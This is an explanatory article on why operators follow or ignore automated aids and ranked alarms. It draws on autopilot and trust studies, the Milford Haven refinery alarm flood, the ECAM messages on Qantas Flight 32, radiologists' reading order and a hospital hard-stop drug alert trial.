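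The designers expected operators to turn on the autopilot before typing and to fly by hand the rest of the time. Kirlik looked at the five people who did both jobs alone, and none of them used the autopilot this way. Two used it nearly all the time and one flew almost entirely by hand. The other two used both, but were no more likely to have the autopilot on while typing than at other times.

Engaging the autopilot took five to ten seconds, and typing took five to fifteen. In the worst case, an operator would spend ten seconds engaging the autopilot to get five seconds of use from it.

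### When engaging it would have paid

Kirlik modelled the task as a Markov decision process, in which a system moves between states, a person chooses an action in each state, and the rewards depend on the state and the action. The four states combined how the scout was flying (by hand or on autopilot) with whether there was typing to do.

The autopilot earned 1 unit per second, even while the operator typed. Flying by hand earned M units per second, but nothing during typing. Engaging the autopilot took T seconds. During that time the operator earned nothing, and lost P units per second if typing was waiting. Kirlik set the average typing session at 10 seconds, the average gap between sessions at 40 seconds, and the time to disengage at one second. An algorithm then found the policy with the highest long-run earnings for many values of M, T and P.

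The planned strategy can be worked out by hand. In each cycle the operator flies for 40 seconds, spends T seconds engaging the autopilot, types for 10 seconds and takes one second to disengage. Average earnings per second are therefore (40M + 10 − PT) / (51 + T). An operator who never uses the autopilot earns 40M / 50, and one who never turns it off earns 1. For an operator who flies 40% better than the autopilot (M = 1.4), the results are:

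| Time to engage | Switching, delay costs nothing | Switching, delay costs 2 per second | Switching, delay costs 5 per second | Always by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 1.27 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 1.12 |
| 4 s | 1.20 | 1.05 | 0.84 | 1.12 |
| 8 s | 1.12 | 0.85 | 0.44 | 1.12 |

Kirlik estimated that the autopilot really took about eight seconds to engage, so switching to it gains nothing even when the typing can wait. The autopilot earns 10 units during the typing, but engaging and disengaging it take nine seconds, in which an operator flying by hand earns about 10 units. When each second of delay lost the operator 5 units, Kirlik found that switching was worthwhile only if the autopilot engaged in a second or less.

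Under the same formulas, always flying by hand beats always using the autopilot if M is above 1.25. A good pilot should therefore always leave the autopilot off and a poor one should always leave it on, which may be what three of the five people were doing.

Kirlik did not report how well each person flew by hand, so it's unclear whether the person who avoided the autopilot was a good pilot. He also built the model after seeing the results and could not measure the penalty for delay. He presented it as a description of what well-adapted operators would do, not of how they decide. The analysis is therefore good evidence that the designers' plan was poor, but weaker evidence about why these five people rejected it. The two who used both modes seemed to fly by hand mostly when they needed precision, because the map cursor was too coarse to place the scout next to its cargo.

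An operator doesn't have to press a button to use a single-alarm display, but following it still means leaving the current task and getting oriented at another robot. If all repairs take equally long, an operator who has already noticed a different stuck robot on camera may do better to repair that one first.

### Trust weighed against self-confidence

Some operators refuse automation even when it would clearly help. Lee and Moray (1992), in *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant that they could control manually or automatically. When a disturbance impaired manual control, very few operators switched to automatic. The others stayed with manual control even when it led to a catastrophic failure. They did switch to manual when the automatic control was faulty.

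Lee and Moray propose that people compare their trust in the automation with their confidence in their own control, and use the automation when trust is higher. Both feelings can be wrong, so this comparison may lead to a different choice from Kirlik's calculation. Lee (1992) also pursued this explanation in his dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*.

Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, expressed this idea as equations. At each step, new trust equals (1 − s) times old trust, plus s times the operator's current belief about how capable the automation is, plus random noise. A small s makes trust slow to change. Self-confidence follows the same rule, using the operator's belief about manual control. When the operator can see how well the automation performs, the belief about the automation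 moves a fraction of the way towards the automation's true capability. Otherwise, the belief drifts back to its starting value.

Suppose an aid deserves a score of 80 out of 100, but the operator starts by giving it 40 and has a self-confidence of 60. If its performance is always visible and each observation closes a quarter of the gap, the operator's belief rises to 50, then 57.5, then 63, and trust eventually follows it past 60. If the performance is visible only while the aid is in use, the operator has no reason to start using it and the belief stays at 40. (This ignores the noise, which might occasionally lead the operator to try it.)

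An operator who sees only the top-priority alarm can't judge whether it should be ranked first, which seems likely to make the operator less willing to use the aid. If the display shows all the alarms and recommends one, the operator can check the ranking without having to follow it.

The dissertation *The influence of trust, self-confidence and task difficulty on automation use* describes a small body of research in which a combination of trust and self-confidence affected people's decisions to turn on the automation, but its accuracy and the task's difficulty did not. If these findings are right, they are a problem for Kirlik's explanation, because accuracy and difficulty should change how useful an aid is.

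FORRT, which keeps a record of replications, lists one attempt to repeat Muir and Moray's (1996) influential pasteuriser study of trust, and classes it as a failure. In the original, trust developed from faith, through dependability, to predictability. In the 2021 replication, dependability was the best predictor of trust throughout, and people used automatic control more than manual, unlike the original operators. The failed replication doesn't refute the comparison between trust and self-confidence, which is a separate claim, but it is a reason for caution about results from one simulated plant.

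### Acting against advice

Reactance is the psychologist Jack Brehm's term for the drive to recover a freedom that someone has removed or threatened. A person who feels it may do the opposite of what an adviser recommends. In *Reactance to Recommendations*, Fitzsimons and Lehmann (2004) tested for this effect in four experiments on consumer choices.

In the second experiment, 90 students compared the taste and calories of four granola bars, two of which were clearly better than the others. They then read that a health magazine strongly recommended one of the two better bars, or strongly recommended against it. The researchers told some students that they might later receive the bar they chose. They told the others that any bar they received would be a random one. The table gives the share who chose the bar in question:

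| Magazine's advice | Choice could affect the bar received | Bar received would be random |
|---|---|---|
| For the bar | 65% | 75% |
| Against the bar | 95% | 44% |

Students with a real choice took the bar more often when the expert advised against it. They were also more confident in their decision than the other groups, but less satisfied with the process. In the fourth experiment, 99 students chose among three cars. When a car magazine advised against the most attractive one, 92% of students who scored high on a reactance questionnaire chose it anyway, compared with about 52% of low scorers.

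None of the four experiments included a group that got no advice, so it's hard to tell how much of the difference came from people defying advice against a product and how much from people resisting advice for it. The closest substitute is the group of students in the first experiment who got advice from a shopper in a mall. Between 59% and 69% of them chose the better bar whatever the shopper thought of it, while 93% of students chose it after an expert advised against it. That supports reactance, although the groups had only about 16 people each. Some of the reported p-values are too small for their test statistics. For example, a chi-squared value of 7.13 is reported with p < .001, but the correct value is about .008, which is still significant.

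More recent evidence supports the general mechanism. *Pushing Reactance Theory* (Zhou, Li and Dillard, 2025) reports a web experiment with 955 participants on advice given by one person to another. The process proposed by reactance theory fitted the data better than its logical alternatives. The study did not repeat the consumer experiments or test advice from a machine.

A single-alarm display may not provoke much reactance. The students in Fitzsimons and Lehmann's study had formed a preference before they read the advice, and the researchers doubted whether the results would generalise to people who got the advice first. A new operator who sees only one alarm may have no other robot in mind. Reactance should be stronger when an operator has already picked a robot from a full list and the system recommends another, or when an experienced operator loses a choice they used to have.

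The robot experiments show little sign of reactance in novices. Search-and-rescue operators reported more frustration when they saw all the alarms than when they saw only one. In Crandall and colleagues' experiment, highlighting the recommended robots made operators choose them more often, whereas strong reactance would have had the reverse effect. Operators did complain about automatic selection, but complaining doesn't show that they would act against a recommendation.

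### Letting people adjust the result

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had earlier found that people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when they have also seen it outperform a human. Most people who had not yet seen any mistakes chose the algorithm. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), the researchers proposed that people might tolerate an imperfect algorithm if they could step in when they thought it was wrong.

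In the first study, 288 people predicted how 20 high school students had ranked on a standardised maths test, and could earn up to $5 for accuracy. The researchers told everyone that the available statistical model's estimates were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. One group had to use either the model's forecasts unchanged or only their own. A second group could adjust each of the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, and a third could replace 10 of the 20. A fourth group saw the model's forecasts and could use them as they liked.

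People were considerably more likely to choose the model when they could change its forecasts, and they made better predictions as a result. In the second study, how much they could change the forecasts made surprisingly little difference. In the third, people who could change the forecasts were more satisfied, more likely to believe that the model was better than they were, and more likely to choose it again.

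Letting people adjust a model's forecasts helps because it gets them to use the model, even though their adjustments often make the forecasts worse. A limit on the size of the adjustments keeps the damage small. If nobody can move a forecast by more than 10 percentiles, a model with an average error of 17.5 percentiles can't end up with an average error above 27.5.

People's preference for forecasts they can modify may have little to do with algorithms. In a supplementary study, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people also preferred another participant's forecasts when they could modify them. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) argued that people generally prefer algorithmic to human judgment, citing the wide use of algorithmic advice in everyday services.

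A single-alarm display could allow a similar adjustment by letting the operator swap the top alarm with the next one. In the earlier example of three broken robots, swapping the first two repairs would add 20 robot-seconds to the total downtime of the shortest-first order, and swapping the last two would add 50. Letting the operator choose any order could add 140, if they did the longest repairs first.

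It is uncertain whether giving operators some control over the aid would lead them to accept it. In Crandall and colleagues' experiment, most operators liked automatic selection least even though they could temporarily veto a robot, but few of them used the veto. Choosing once whether to use a forecasting model is also rather different from deciding every minute whether to obey an alarm.

### Telling the explanations apart

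All four explanations predict that operators will sometimes ignore the alarm, so counting how often they do it can't decide between them. They differ on when it should happen and what should reduce it:

| Explanation | When the operator would ignore the alarm | What should reduce this |
|---|---|---|
| Price of using the aid | When the robot is hard to get oriented to, or the alarm interrupts other work | A faster way to reach the robot and see its situation |
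| Trust below self-confidence | After poor rankings, or when confident of choosing better | Evidence of how well the rankings perform |
| Reactance | When the alarm conflicts with a choice already made | Advice that arrives before the operator has a preference |
| Lack of any adjustment | After seeing the aid make mistakes that the operator can't correct | A small power to change the order |

Researchers could test whether operators leave an aid unused because of its current drawbacks or because they have lost trust in it by making the aid worse for a while and then restoring it. Operators who weigh only the aid's current benefits and drawbacks should return to it as soon as the improvement is apparent, while those who have lost trust should return slowly. To test for reactance, researchers could compare operators who get a recommendation with a group that gets none. Operators who distrust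 the aid should ignore it and choose the recommended robot about as often as the group without advice, while those showing reactance should choose it less often than that group.

If operators rarely press a swap button but follow the alarms more often when they have one, the benefit must come mostly from having the option, because the order of repairs has hardly changed. More than one explanation may be true, and an operator under time pressure may have several reasons to ignore the same alarm.

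### When people follow the aid too much

Disuse is the underuse of automation. It is the opposite of what Parasuraman and Riley call "misuse", an overreliance on automation that can lead people to monitor badly or make biased decisions. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001) reported in *A Framework of Automation Use* that people often make both errors, and tried to explain them together through cognitive, social and motivational processes.

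Relying on an aid too little or too much can make the operator and the aid perform worse together than one of them would alone. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, note that operators often rely too little on alarm systems, and that the two together are then worse at telling real problems from harmless events than the alarm system is by itself. The review *Trust in automation* gives an example of relying too much, the grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew relied on a navigation system that had stopped working properly.

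Getting operators to follow an aid more often does not always improve their decisions. Suppose an aid recommends one of two robots 100 times and is right 80 times. An operator who always follows it makes 80 good choices. An operator who overrides 8 of the correct recommendations and 10 of the 20 wrong ones makes 82. An operator who overrides 18 recommendations at random makes about 69. The last two operators follow the aid equally often, so comparing their compliance rates would not show that one uses it much better.

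A single-alarm display makes selective overriding hard, because the operator has no other alarms to compare with the one on the panel.

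## Alarm floods in a refinery and an airliner

The operators in the search-and-rescue experiments dealt with about one broken robot a minute, but industrial alarms can come much faster. In the last 11 minutes before an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994, there were, by the usual count, 275 alarms, or about one every two and a half seconds. Engineers call this an alarm flood. The pilots of Qantas Flight 32, an Airbus A380 that had an engine burst in November 2010, also faced a flood, but their aircraft ranked the messages and attached a procedure to each.

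### Milford Haven

A thunderstorm that morning upset several of the refinery's units. Operators shut most of them down but left running the one that cracks heavy oil into lighter products. Liquid kept flowing into one of its vessels, the debutaniser, and could not leave because the outlet valve had stuck shut, although the control system showed it as open. The excess eventually passed into the flare system, where a drum catches liquid before it can reach the flare. The drum overfilled, and liquid ran into a corroded pipe, which broke. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded some five hours after the trouble began, injuring 26 people.

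The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, investigated the explosion. Its summary, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, lists several causes: the misreported valve, poor maintenance, a modification that nobody had assessed for its consequences, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. The summary also criticises the control room, where operators had too many alarms to respond effectively and screens that gave them no overview of the process.

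The control system reportedly classed nearly nine in ten of its alarms as high priority, so the priority labels gave the operators little help in distinguishing one alarm from another.

The operators needed to know that liquid was entering the debutaniser but not leaving it, and that the flare drum was filling. They could have inferred the first by comparing the flows in and out, but an alarm list doesn't show that comparison, and the valve reading was misleading. The drum's high-level alarm seems to have been among the many alarms they missed.

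A single-alarm display could have helped only with the drum, and only with better priorities. If each alarm took ten seconds to read and answer, the operators could have got through 66 of the 275 before the explosion. If about 240 shared the top priority and the display showed them in order of arrival, an alarm at a random point in the queue would have had a little over a one in four chance of reaching the screen. If only 14 had top priority and the drum's alarm was one of them, the operators could have answered all 14 in less than two and a half minutes at the same rate. Most of the benefit comes from the ranking, and a full list sorted the same way would also have provided it.

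### What the industry guidance asks for

The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) short account of the accident, *milford haven incident summary 24 jul 94*, includes the lesson that a plant should have no more alarms than its control board operator can effectively monitor. Another lesson is that flare drums need critical high-level alarms that promptly start the removal of liquid.

Two documents turned the first lesson into numbers. EEMUA 191 is a guide from a British association of companies that own and run industrial plant, and first appeared in 1999. ISA-18.2 is an American standard from the International Society of Automation. Their best-known targets are these:

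| Measure | Target or threshold |
|---|---|
| Average rate for one operator (ISA-18.2) | About 1 alarm in ten minutes is acceptable, and about 2 is the most that is manageable |
| Start and end of a flood (ISA-18.2) | Starts above 10 alarms in ten minutes, ends below 5 |
| First ten minutes after a major upset (EEMUA 191) | Under 10 should be manageable, 20 to 100 is hard to cope with, over 100 is excessive |
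| Share of alarms in each priority class (ISA-18.2) | About 80% low, 15% medium and 5% high |

The Milford Haven rate works out at 250 alarms in ten minutes. If two operators had split them evenly, each would still have had more than EEMUA's limit for an excessive load. EEMUA's limits are sensible round numbers based mainly on plant surveys and experience, not measurements of the point at which people fail.

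Both documents start from the principle that an alarm should require the operator to do something, so a message that a pump has started as planned belongs in a log. Engineers then set each alarm's priority by how bad the consequences would be if nobody responded and how much time the operator has to act. Applying shortest job first in a refinery might instead put a ten-second reset ahead of an overflowing drum.

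The guidance also allows plants to reduce the number of alarms further by hiding some in controlled ways. Engineers can program the system to suppress alarms that follow from a known event, such as the low-flow alarms downstream of a pump that has just stopped. An operator can shelve an alarm, which removes it from the list for a limited time. Maintenance staff can take an alarm out of service while they repair its sensor.

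Shelving lets the operator decide which alarms to hide. Programmed suppression works more like a single-alarm display, because an engineer decided months or years earlier which alarms the operator would not need to see. If the pump stops and a pipe breaks downstream at the same moment, the rule may hide the alarm that would have revealed the break.

Neither document recommends showing the operator a single alarm. Both assume that operators will have a summary of all current alarms, which they can sort and filter. The closest thing to a single-alarm display is the "first-out" alarm, which marks whichever alarm in a related group came first. It points the operator towards the likely cause of a cascade, but it doesn't show the order in which to handle the alarms.

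### How the A380 ranks its failures

Airbus took the ranking much further. Its electronic centralised aircraft monitor (ECAM) checks the aircraft's systems for failures and displays the procedure for dealing with any it detects. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) final report on Flight 32, *In-flight uncontained engine failure overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013), describes the system in detail.

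Failures have three levels. A level 3 failure affects the safety of the aircraft. It appears in red with a sound, and the crew should respond immediately. A level 2 failure appears in amber with a different sound, and the crew should take note and then act. A level 1 failure means a system is degraded. It appears in amber without a sound, and the crew only needs to be aware of it.

When several failures occur together, a fixed program ranks them and displays the procedure for the most important one first. The pilot who is not flying reads each step aloud, carries it out and marks it as complete. For some controls, both pilots must confirm that they have the right switch before either touches it. Airbus expects the crew to finish each procedure before starting the next, but if a more important failure appears, its procedure displaces the current one. If a message disappears, the crew may treat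 it as no longer applicable and stop the procedure.

After the last procedure, a status page lists the systems that no longer work, the limits that now apply, and any steps the crew must take later, such as before the approach. The pilots can also call up a system diagram or a checklist of their choice at any point.

ECAM is not quite a single-alarm display, because the screen can show the start of the next item. However, the ATSB notes that when the procedures at the top are long, less important messages may not be visible at first. Airbus trains crews to follow the order ECAM gives, so the order is nearly mandatory, but the actions are still advice because a pilot has to carry them out and can decline.

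ECAM also holds back messages according to the phase of flight, for example to avoid distracting the crew during take-off. It divides a flight into 12 phases, each with its own list of messages to hold back.

### Flight 32

The A380 left Singapore for Sydney on 4 November 2010 with 469 people on board. It was climbing through 7,000 feet when a turbine disc in the second engine burst. Pieces of the disc went through the left wing and into the belly, damaging about 650 wires. One piece cut a bundle of wires in the front of the wing, and another cut a bundle in the belly that included backup wiring for some of the same systems.

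The crew later recalled warnings in 17 areas, including both hydraulic systems, the electrical supply, the brakes, the landing gear, the wing slats and the fuel system. Several areas had more than one message.

No recording exists of what the pilots said as they worked through the list, because the voice recorder kept only the last two hours and ran long enough to record over that part of the flight. The ATSB reconstructed the most likely sequence of events from the aircraft's computers and the crew's memories.

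| Minutes after the first message | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Turbine overheat warning for engine 2 |
| 9 to 11 | Crew open the engine and hydraulic pages to check whether ECAM is reliable |
| 17 | Aircraft enters a holding pattern |
| 36 | Last procedure on the list finished, status page appears |
| 44 | Crew start the auxiliary power unit to ease the electrical faults |
| 73 | Crew finish reviewing the systems and begin preparing to land |
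| 87 | Aircraft leaves the holding pattern |
| 106 | Touchdown |

The pilots had told air traffic control that they would need about 30 minutes. By their own account, the initial procedures took about 50 minutes. In the reconstruction, the list was complete after 36 minutes, so the 50-minute figure may include the review of the status page and the attempt to restore electrical power.

The crew mostly took the messages in the order displayed, but they stopped once to question them. About nine minutes in, they saw that an upcoming message concerned the yellow hydraulic system, which was powered by engines 3 and 4 on the right. All the damage seemed to be on the left, where the green system ran, so the pilots wondered whether ECAM itself had failed. They checked the engine and hydraulic pages, talked it over for some time, and decided to carry on with the procedures as they came. Airbus later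 told the ATSB that every message had corresponded to a real condition.

The crew overrode it when managing the fuel system. Fuel was leaking from the left wing, and they declined to start any further transfers because they did not know which parts of the system were intact. Transferring fuel is a reasonable response to an imbalance between intact tanks, but if one tank has a hole in it, the transfer might only feed the leak. One fuel page stayed on the screen for just over eight minutes while the pilots tried to understand the diagram before touching anything.

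Leaving the fuel unbalanced seems to have done little harm. In simulator sessions the following April, Airbus tested a range of imbalances, and pilots rated the effect on the aircraft's handling as minor. The crew of Flight 32 did not have that result when they were judging a risk that the procedure was not written for.

### Where the ranking's assumptions gave way

A fixed ranking works best if failures are separate and a completed procedure stays completed. The damage to Flight 32 broke both conditions.

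The first procedure, for the overheating turbine, required the crew to reduce thrust to idle and then watch the engine for 30 seconds. During that wait, a fire warning appeared for a second or two and displaced the overheat warning. When the fire warning vanished, the overheat procedure returned and the 30-second wait started over.

Later, some fuel procedures that the crew had already finished reappeared. One step had been to reset the computer that measures fuel quantity, and the reset recalled the related procedures. An advisory about low oil in engine 2 also kept returning, although the crew had shut that engine down in the first few minutes.

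At least one message overstated the problem. It indicated that the aircraft had lost its protections against flying too slowly or too steeply, when it had lost only one of them, the automatic increase to full thrust. Two low-energy alerts and a stall warning sounded before touchdown, and the ATSB found that all three were genuine.

The rule that holds messages back by phase of flight also failed. Some of the remaining messages should have appeared once the aircraft had parked and its engines had stopped. But the damage had cut the controls for engine 1, which ran for about three hours after landing until firefighters stopped it with foam. ECAM therefore did not register the end of the flight, and those messages stayed hidden.

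Rules for single failures can go wrong when failures add up. The clearest example is a related laptop application, which the crew used to work out whether they could stop on the runway at Singapore. It multiplied the normal landing distance by a factor for each broken system, and at or below the maximum landing weight it added a safety margin to each factor. When the crew entered nine broken systems and the maximum landing weight, the calculated distance was longer than the runway, so the program gave no result.

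A hypothetical margin of 10%, applied nine times, would multiply the distance by 1.1 to the ninth power, or about 2.4. Above the maximum weight, the program applied the margin only once, so it could calculate a shorter distance for a heavier aircraft. The aircraft was about 41 tonnes over the limit, and when the crew entered its true weight, the program calculated that they could stop with 100 metres to spare. Each margin was reasonable for one failure, but nobody seems to have considered the combined effect of nine. Airbus has since changed the calculation.

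### What the ordered list left out

The crew spent 36 minutes on the procedures and then another 36 reviewing the aircraft's systems before they turned to the landing. They went through the status page for seven minutes, started the auxiliary power unit, and opened one system page after another to find out what still worked. They said they began to understand what the engine failure had done to the aircraft only around the end of this review.

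Some of that second period would have been necessary with any display, but dealing with each failure in turn left much of the overall picture to put together afterwards. Lewis and colleagues suspected something similar in their single-alarm condition, where operators learned little about the rest of the team. The refinery operators also lacked an overview, even though they had a list of every alarm. Neither a full list nor a ranked one seems to provide an overview, which is a good reason to design a separate display for it.

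The procedures also left the pilots little time for other information. Cabin crew who saw the damaged wing tried to call the captain and got no answer. The airline sent a message that it was receiving multiple failure reports from the aircraft, and the pilots had time only to acknowledge the message. They learned what the leak looked like because the second officer walked back through the cabin, where a passenger who was also a Qantas pilot pointed out the picture from the tail camera.

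The second officer was free to go because five pilots were in the cockpit, two of them for a check flight, and the aircraft needs only two. The ATSB thought that a crew of two would probably have managed in a similar way, though they might have flown for longer or left some less important tasks undone. That seems plausible for this flight, which had good weather, plenty of fuel and a working autopilot. It is less reassuring about ranked lists in general, because an aircraft with a spreading fire could not have circled for over an hour.

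### Comparing the two emergencies

The airliner landed and the refinery exploded, but the two cases differ in too many other ways to show that ranking alarms works. The A380 was stable, and its pilots could hold it in much the same state while they read the messages. Conditions at the refinery kept changing, and each minute of delay put more liquid into the drum. The pilots also had a procedure for each message. Without such procedures, an operator who picks the right alarm from a flood still has to work out the response.

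The alarm system was not the only thing that went wrong at Milford Haven. A valve read open when it was shut, which perfect alarm priorities would not have fixed, and HSE also criticised the attempts to keep the unit running. Shutting it down earlier would probably have prevented the explosion, whatever the screens showed.

The cases do support a narrower claim, that the two designs fail in different ways. An operator facing an unranked flood may never reach the message that matters. With a ranked sequence, the operator reaches the top message at once but depends on assumptions made long before the emergency, and may spend time on steps that the damage has made useless or harmful. The Flight 32 crew could catch such steps because ECAM also let them look at the systems behind the messages. They could open the hydraulic page when they doubted the yellow hydraulic warning, and study the fuel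 page when they doubted the fuel transfers.

### A controlled test with airline crews

Airbus's simulator sessions could have tested how crews respond to the ranked messages, but the engineers were studying how the aircraft handled. They also simulated failures of whole systems instead of individual wires, which may have changed the messages that appeared.

Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, put professional crews in a NASA flight simulator and gave them conflicting signs of engine trouble. An electronic checklist that sensed the aircraft's condition recommended shutting down engine 1, but the ordinary engine instruments showed that engine 1 was recovering and that engine 2 had worse damage. Among crews with the automatic checklist, 75% shut down engine 1, compared with 25% of those with a paper checklist.

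The experiment involved few crews, so the exact percentages mean little. It tested a wrong recommendation but did not measure how often real systems make one, and it did not compare one message with many. But it bears directly on the argument that advice is safe because people can decline it, since most of these crews followed the recommendation despite having the evidence against it in front of them. The Flight 32 pilots did check, but they had extra colleagues and, once they had decided to hold, plenty of time, both of which the simulator crews lacked.

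## Hospital software that orders or blocks doctors' choices

Hospital studies can compare large numbers of professionals doing their ordinary work, whereas the refinery explosion and Flight 32 have no comparison group, and the robot experiments relied on novices with a short training session. In one hospital study, radiologists who chose their own reading order worked more slowly. In another, an alert that doctors could hardly override made them less likely to prescribe a risky pair of drugs, but four patients got needed treatment late or not at all.

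### Radiologists who read scans out of turn

In *Discretionary Task Ordering*, Ibanez, Clark and colleagues (2018) analysed 2.4 million readings by doctors at a company that interprets scans for hospitals. The records date from 2005 to 2007, according to the careers site Ladders. A central system randomly assigned each new X-ray, CT, MRI or ultrasound case to a doctor's queue. The doctors worked alone and could open any case in their queue. Quartz's *Giving employees flexibility is all the rage* reported from an earlier draft that the company had an implicit policy that doctors should read cases in the order they received them. The doctors departed from that order more than 42% of the time.

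When doctors skipped ahead, they tended to group similar cases, for example by reading one chest X-ray after another, or to pick cases they expected to finish quickly, which amounts to shortest job first. More experienced doctors skipped ahead more often.

Both Quartz and Zipkin (2017), in *Flexibility Can Actually Hurt Your Productivity*, report that taking cases out of order added 13% to the time per case. Health Imaging quotes the researchers' estimate that keeping to the order would have saved 2,494 hours a year and raised annual profits by 3%. If the company read about a million cases a year, the time saved would be roughly 20 seconds for each case taken out of order.

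### Separating cause from selection

Simply comparing reading times for cases read in and out of turn could mislead, because doctors may skip ahead when the first case looks confusing or leave hard cases until later. The times would then partly reflect which cases they picked. Ibanez and colleagues used the random assignment of cases to get around this problem. By chance, some queues gave doctors more reason to skip ahead, such as a quick case farther back or one of the same type as the case just finished.

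Suppose doctors skip ahead 50% of the time when the queue holds a tempting case and 30% of the time when it doesn't. If the average reading takes 202 seconds with a tempting case in the queue and 198 without, and the queues are otherwise alike, the extra four seconds per reading come from 20 additional skips in every 100 readings. Each skip therefore adds 4 / 0.20 = 20 seconds. Economists call this the method of instrumental variables. The researchers used a more elaborate version, with one equation for whether a doctor skipped ahead and another for the reading time. They adjusted both for the type of case, the number of images, the size and variety of the queue, and the doctor.

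The method assumes that a tempting case affects reading time only when the doctor takes it. This assumption could be wrong if a doctor spends ten seconds considering a quick case and then reads the first one after all. The model would attribute the delay to skipping, although having the choice caused it.

The coefficients in the paper's online appendix give the following differences for a doctor with no experience at the company. The baseline is the first case in the queue, when that case is neither the quickest one waiting nor the same type as the previous case.

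| Case the doctor reads | Change in reading time | Change after also adjusting for hospital |
|---|---|---|
| First in the queue, same type as the last | 1% shorter | 1% shorter |
| Out of turn, same type as the last | 6% longer | 2% longer |
| Out of turn, neither similar nor quickest | 9% longer | 5% longer |
| Out of turn, quickest in the queue | 15% longer | 11% longer |

The model compares each case with others of its type, so the last row means that an X-ray that usually takes two minutes took about 18 seconds longer. It doesn't mean that quick cases took longer than slow ones.

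Ibanez and colleagues present the adjustment for hospital as a robustness check. The effect keeps the same direction, but the basic slowdown from skipping ahead falls by almost half, so the 13% in the press reports may be too high.

### Which departures did least harm

Doctors who departed from the queue order lost the least time when they skipped ahead to a similar case, but they were still slower than if they had kept to the order. When the queue happened to put two similar cases together, the second took about 1% less time. Repetition evidently helps a little, but searching for a similar case took more time than it saved. Software could spare doctors this search by grouping similar cases in advance, as the shortest-first display may have spared robot operators a search.

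Picking the quickest case added the most time, at least as a percentage. This may be partly because 15 seconds of searching adds 12.5% to a two-minute case but only 2.5% to a ten-minute one. But after a doctor read the quickest case, the next one also took about 3% longer than usual, which a fixed search time can't explain. Perhaps the cases doctors keep putting off are harder than others of their type.

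Experience only slowly reduced the penalty for skipping ahead. In a version of the model that measures experience by the number of cases read, reading 20,000 cases lowered the penalty by about half a percentage point.

María Ibanez told Quartz that searching the queue takes longer than people realise. If that is the main cause, the measured reading times must include some of the time spent choosing. Crandall and colleagues did not report choosing time for their robot operators. The radiology result suggests that people can save substantial time when they don't have to choose.

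Patients were not necessarily worse off. Suppose a ten-minute case is first in the queue and a two-minute case is second. The results are ready after 10 and 12 minutes, for a total wait of 22 minutes. If the doctor takes the quick case first and needs 15% longer for it, the results are ready after 2.3 and 12.3 minutes, for a total of 14.6. This takes the doctor 18 seconds longer but cuts the patients' combined wait by more than seven minutes. The researchers measured the time doctors spent, which matters most to the company paying the doctors.

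No one locked the order in the study. It estimates what would have happened if doctors had not skipped ahead, which may differ from what happens when software stops them. One researcher quoted by Imaging Technology News has proposed a partial lock that would hide some routine scans from radiologists when urgent ones are close to their deadlines. He expected a well-designed version to cost almost nothing. His proposal is similar to the attention scheduling hypothesis, which did not do especially well with robot operators.

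### An alert that doctors could hardly get past

Most prescribing software only warns the doctor about a dangerous drug combination and lets the order through if the doctor insists, which doctors usually do. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, cites an estimate that clinicians override between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Requiring doctors to respond to an alert may not help much. In *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) tested such an alert for warfarin combined with common anti-inflammatory painkillers and found that it worked no better than a passive one.

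The same group also tried nearly blocking clinicians from prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes bleeding much more likely in people taking warfarin. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes the trial, which the team had published the year before. At two Philadelphia hospitals, pharmacists already phoned clinicians who ordered both drugs, but some clinicians kept prescribing them together.

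In the trial, half the clinicians kept this arrangement. For the other half, the software refused the order and displayed a message that the combination was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. The software would accept a warfarin order once the clinician stopped the antibiotic. To prescribe the antibiotic anyway, the clinician had to phone the pharmacy or state that it was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. Clinicians got past only seven alerts during the trial by giving that reason.

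HealthExec's *CPOE hard-stop alerts have limitations* reports that researchers randomised 1,981 clinicians and analysed 1,971, nearly all resident physicians. In the group without the alert, the researchers counted the orders that would have triggered it.

| | Near-block | Usual phone call |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians analysed | 985 | 986 |
| Clinicians whose orders triggered an alert, or would have | 55 | 45 |
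| Patients involved | 52 | 44 |
| Alerts analysed | 194 | 148 |
| Drug not reordered within ten minutes | 57% | 13.5% |

The last row shows the main outcome. The share of alerts followed by a new order fell from 86.5% to about 43%, or by roughly half. Strom and Schinnar report an 88% lower likelihood of reordering, but that figure is a reduction in odds. The alert worked best in its first three months and then became steadily less effective, although the groups still differed at the end.

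The study treated not reordering a drug within ten minutes as a sign of good prescribing, which is an odd measure. A clinician who obeyed the message, stopped the antibiotic and promptly reordered the warfarin would seem to count as a failure. This could have happened often, since 78 of the 83 reorders in the alert group were for warfarin. The measure would also count it as a success when a clinician gave up on a drug that the patient urgently needed.

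### Four delays and an early end

Each month the researchers checked for patients who had gone without a drug they needed because of the alert, and they found four. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, never got it as a preventive treatment. The other two waited one day and three days for warfarin. The hospitals' ethics board judged this serious enough to stop the trial on 13 February 2007, about a month before its planned end.

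According to Penn Medicine, the university's health system, the board had first rejected the study because it thought the alert so obviously beneficial that withholding it from the other group would be unethical. It later approved the trial with monthly monitoring, without which the four delays might have gone unnoticed.

Accounts differ on whether the alert harmed patients. Brian Strom told HealthExec that it had "later caused harm", while Penn Medicine said that none of the four patients was harmed. Strom and Schinnar report that the patients' records showed no infection or blood clot that the delays could have caused. The alert seems to have put four patients at risk but caused no documented injury.

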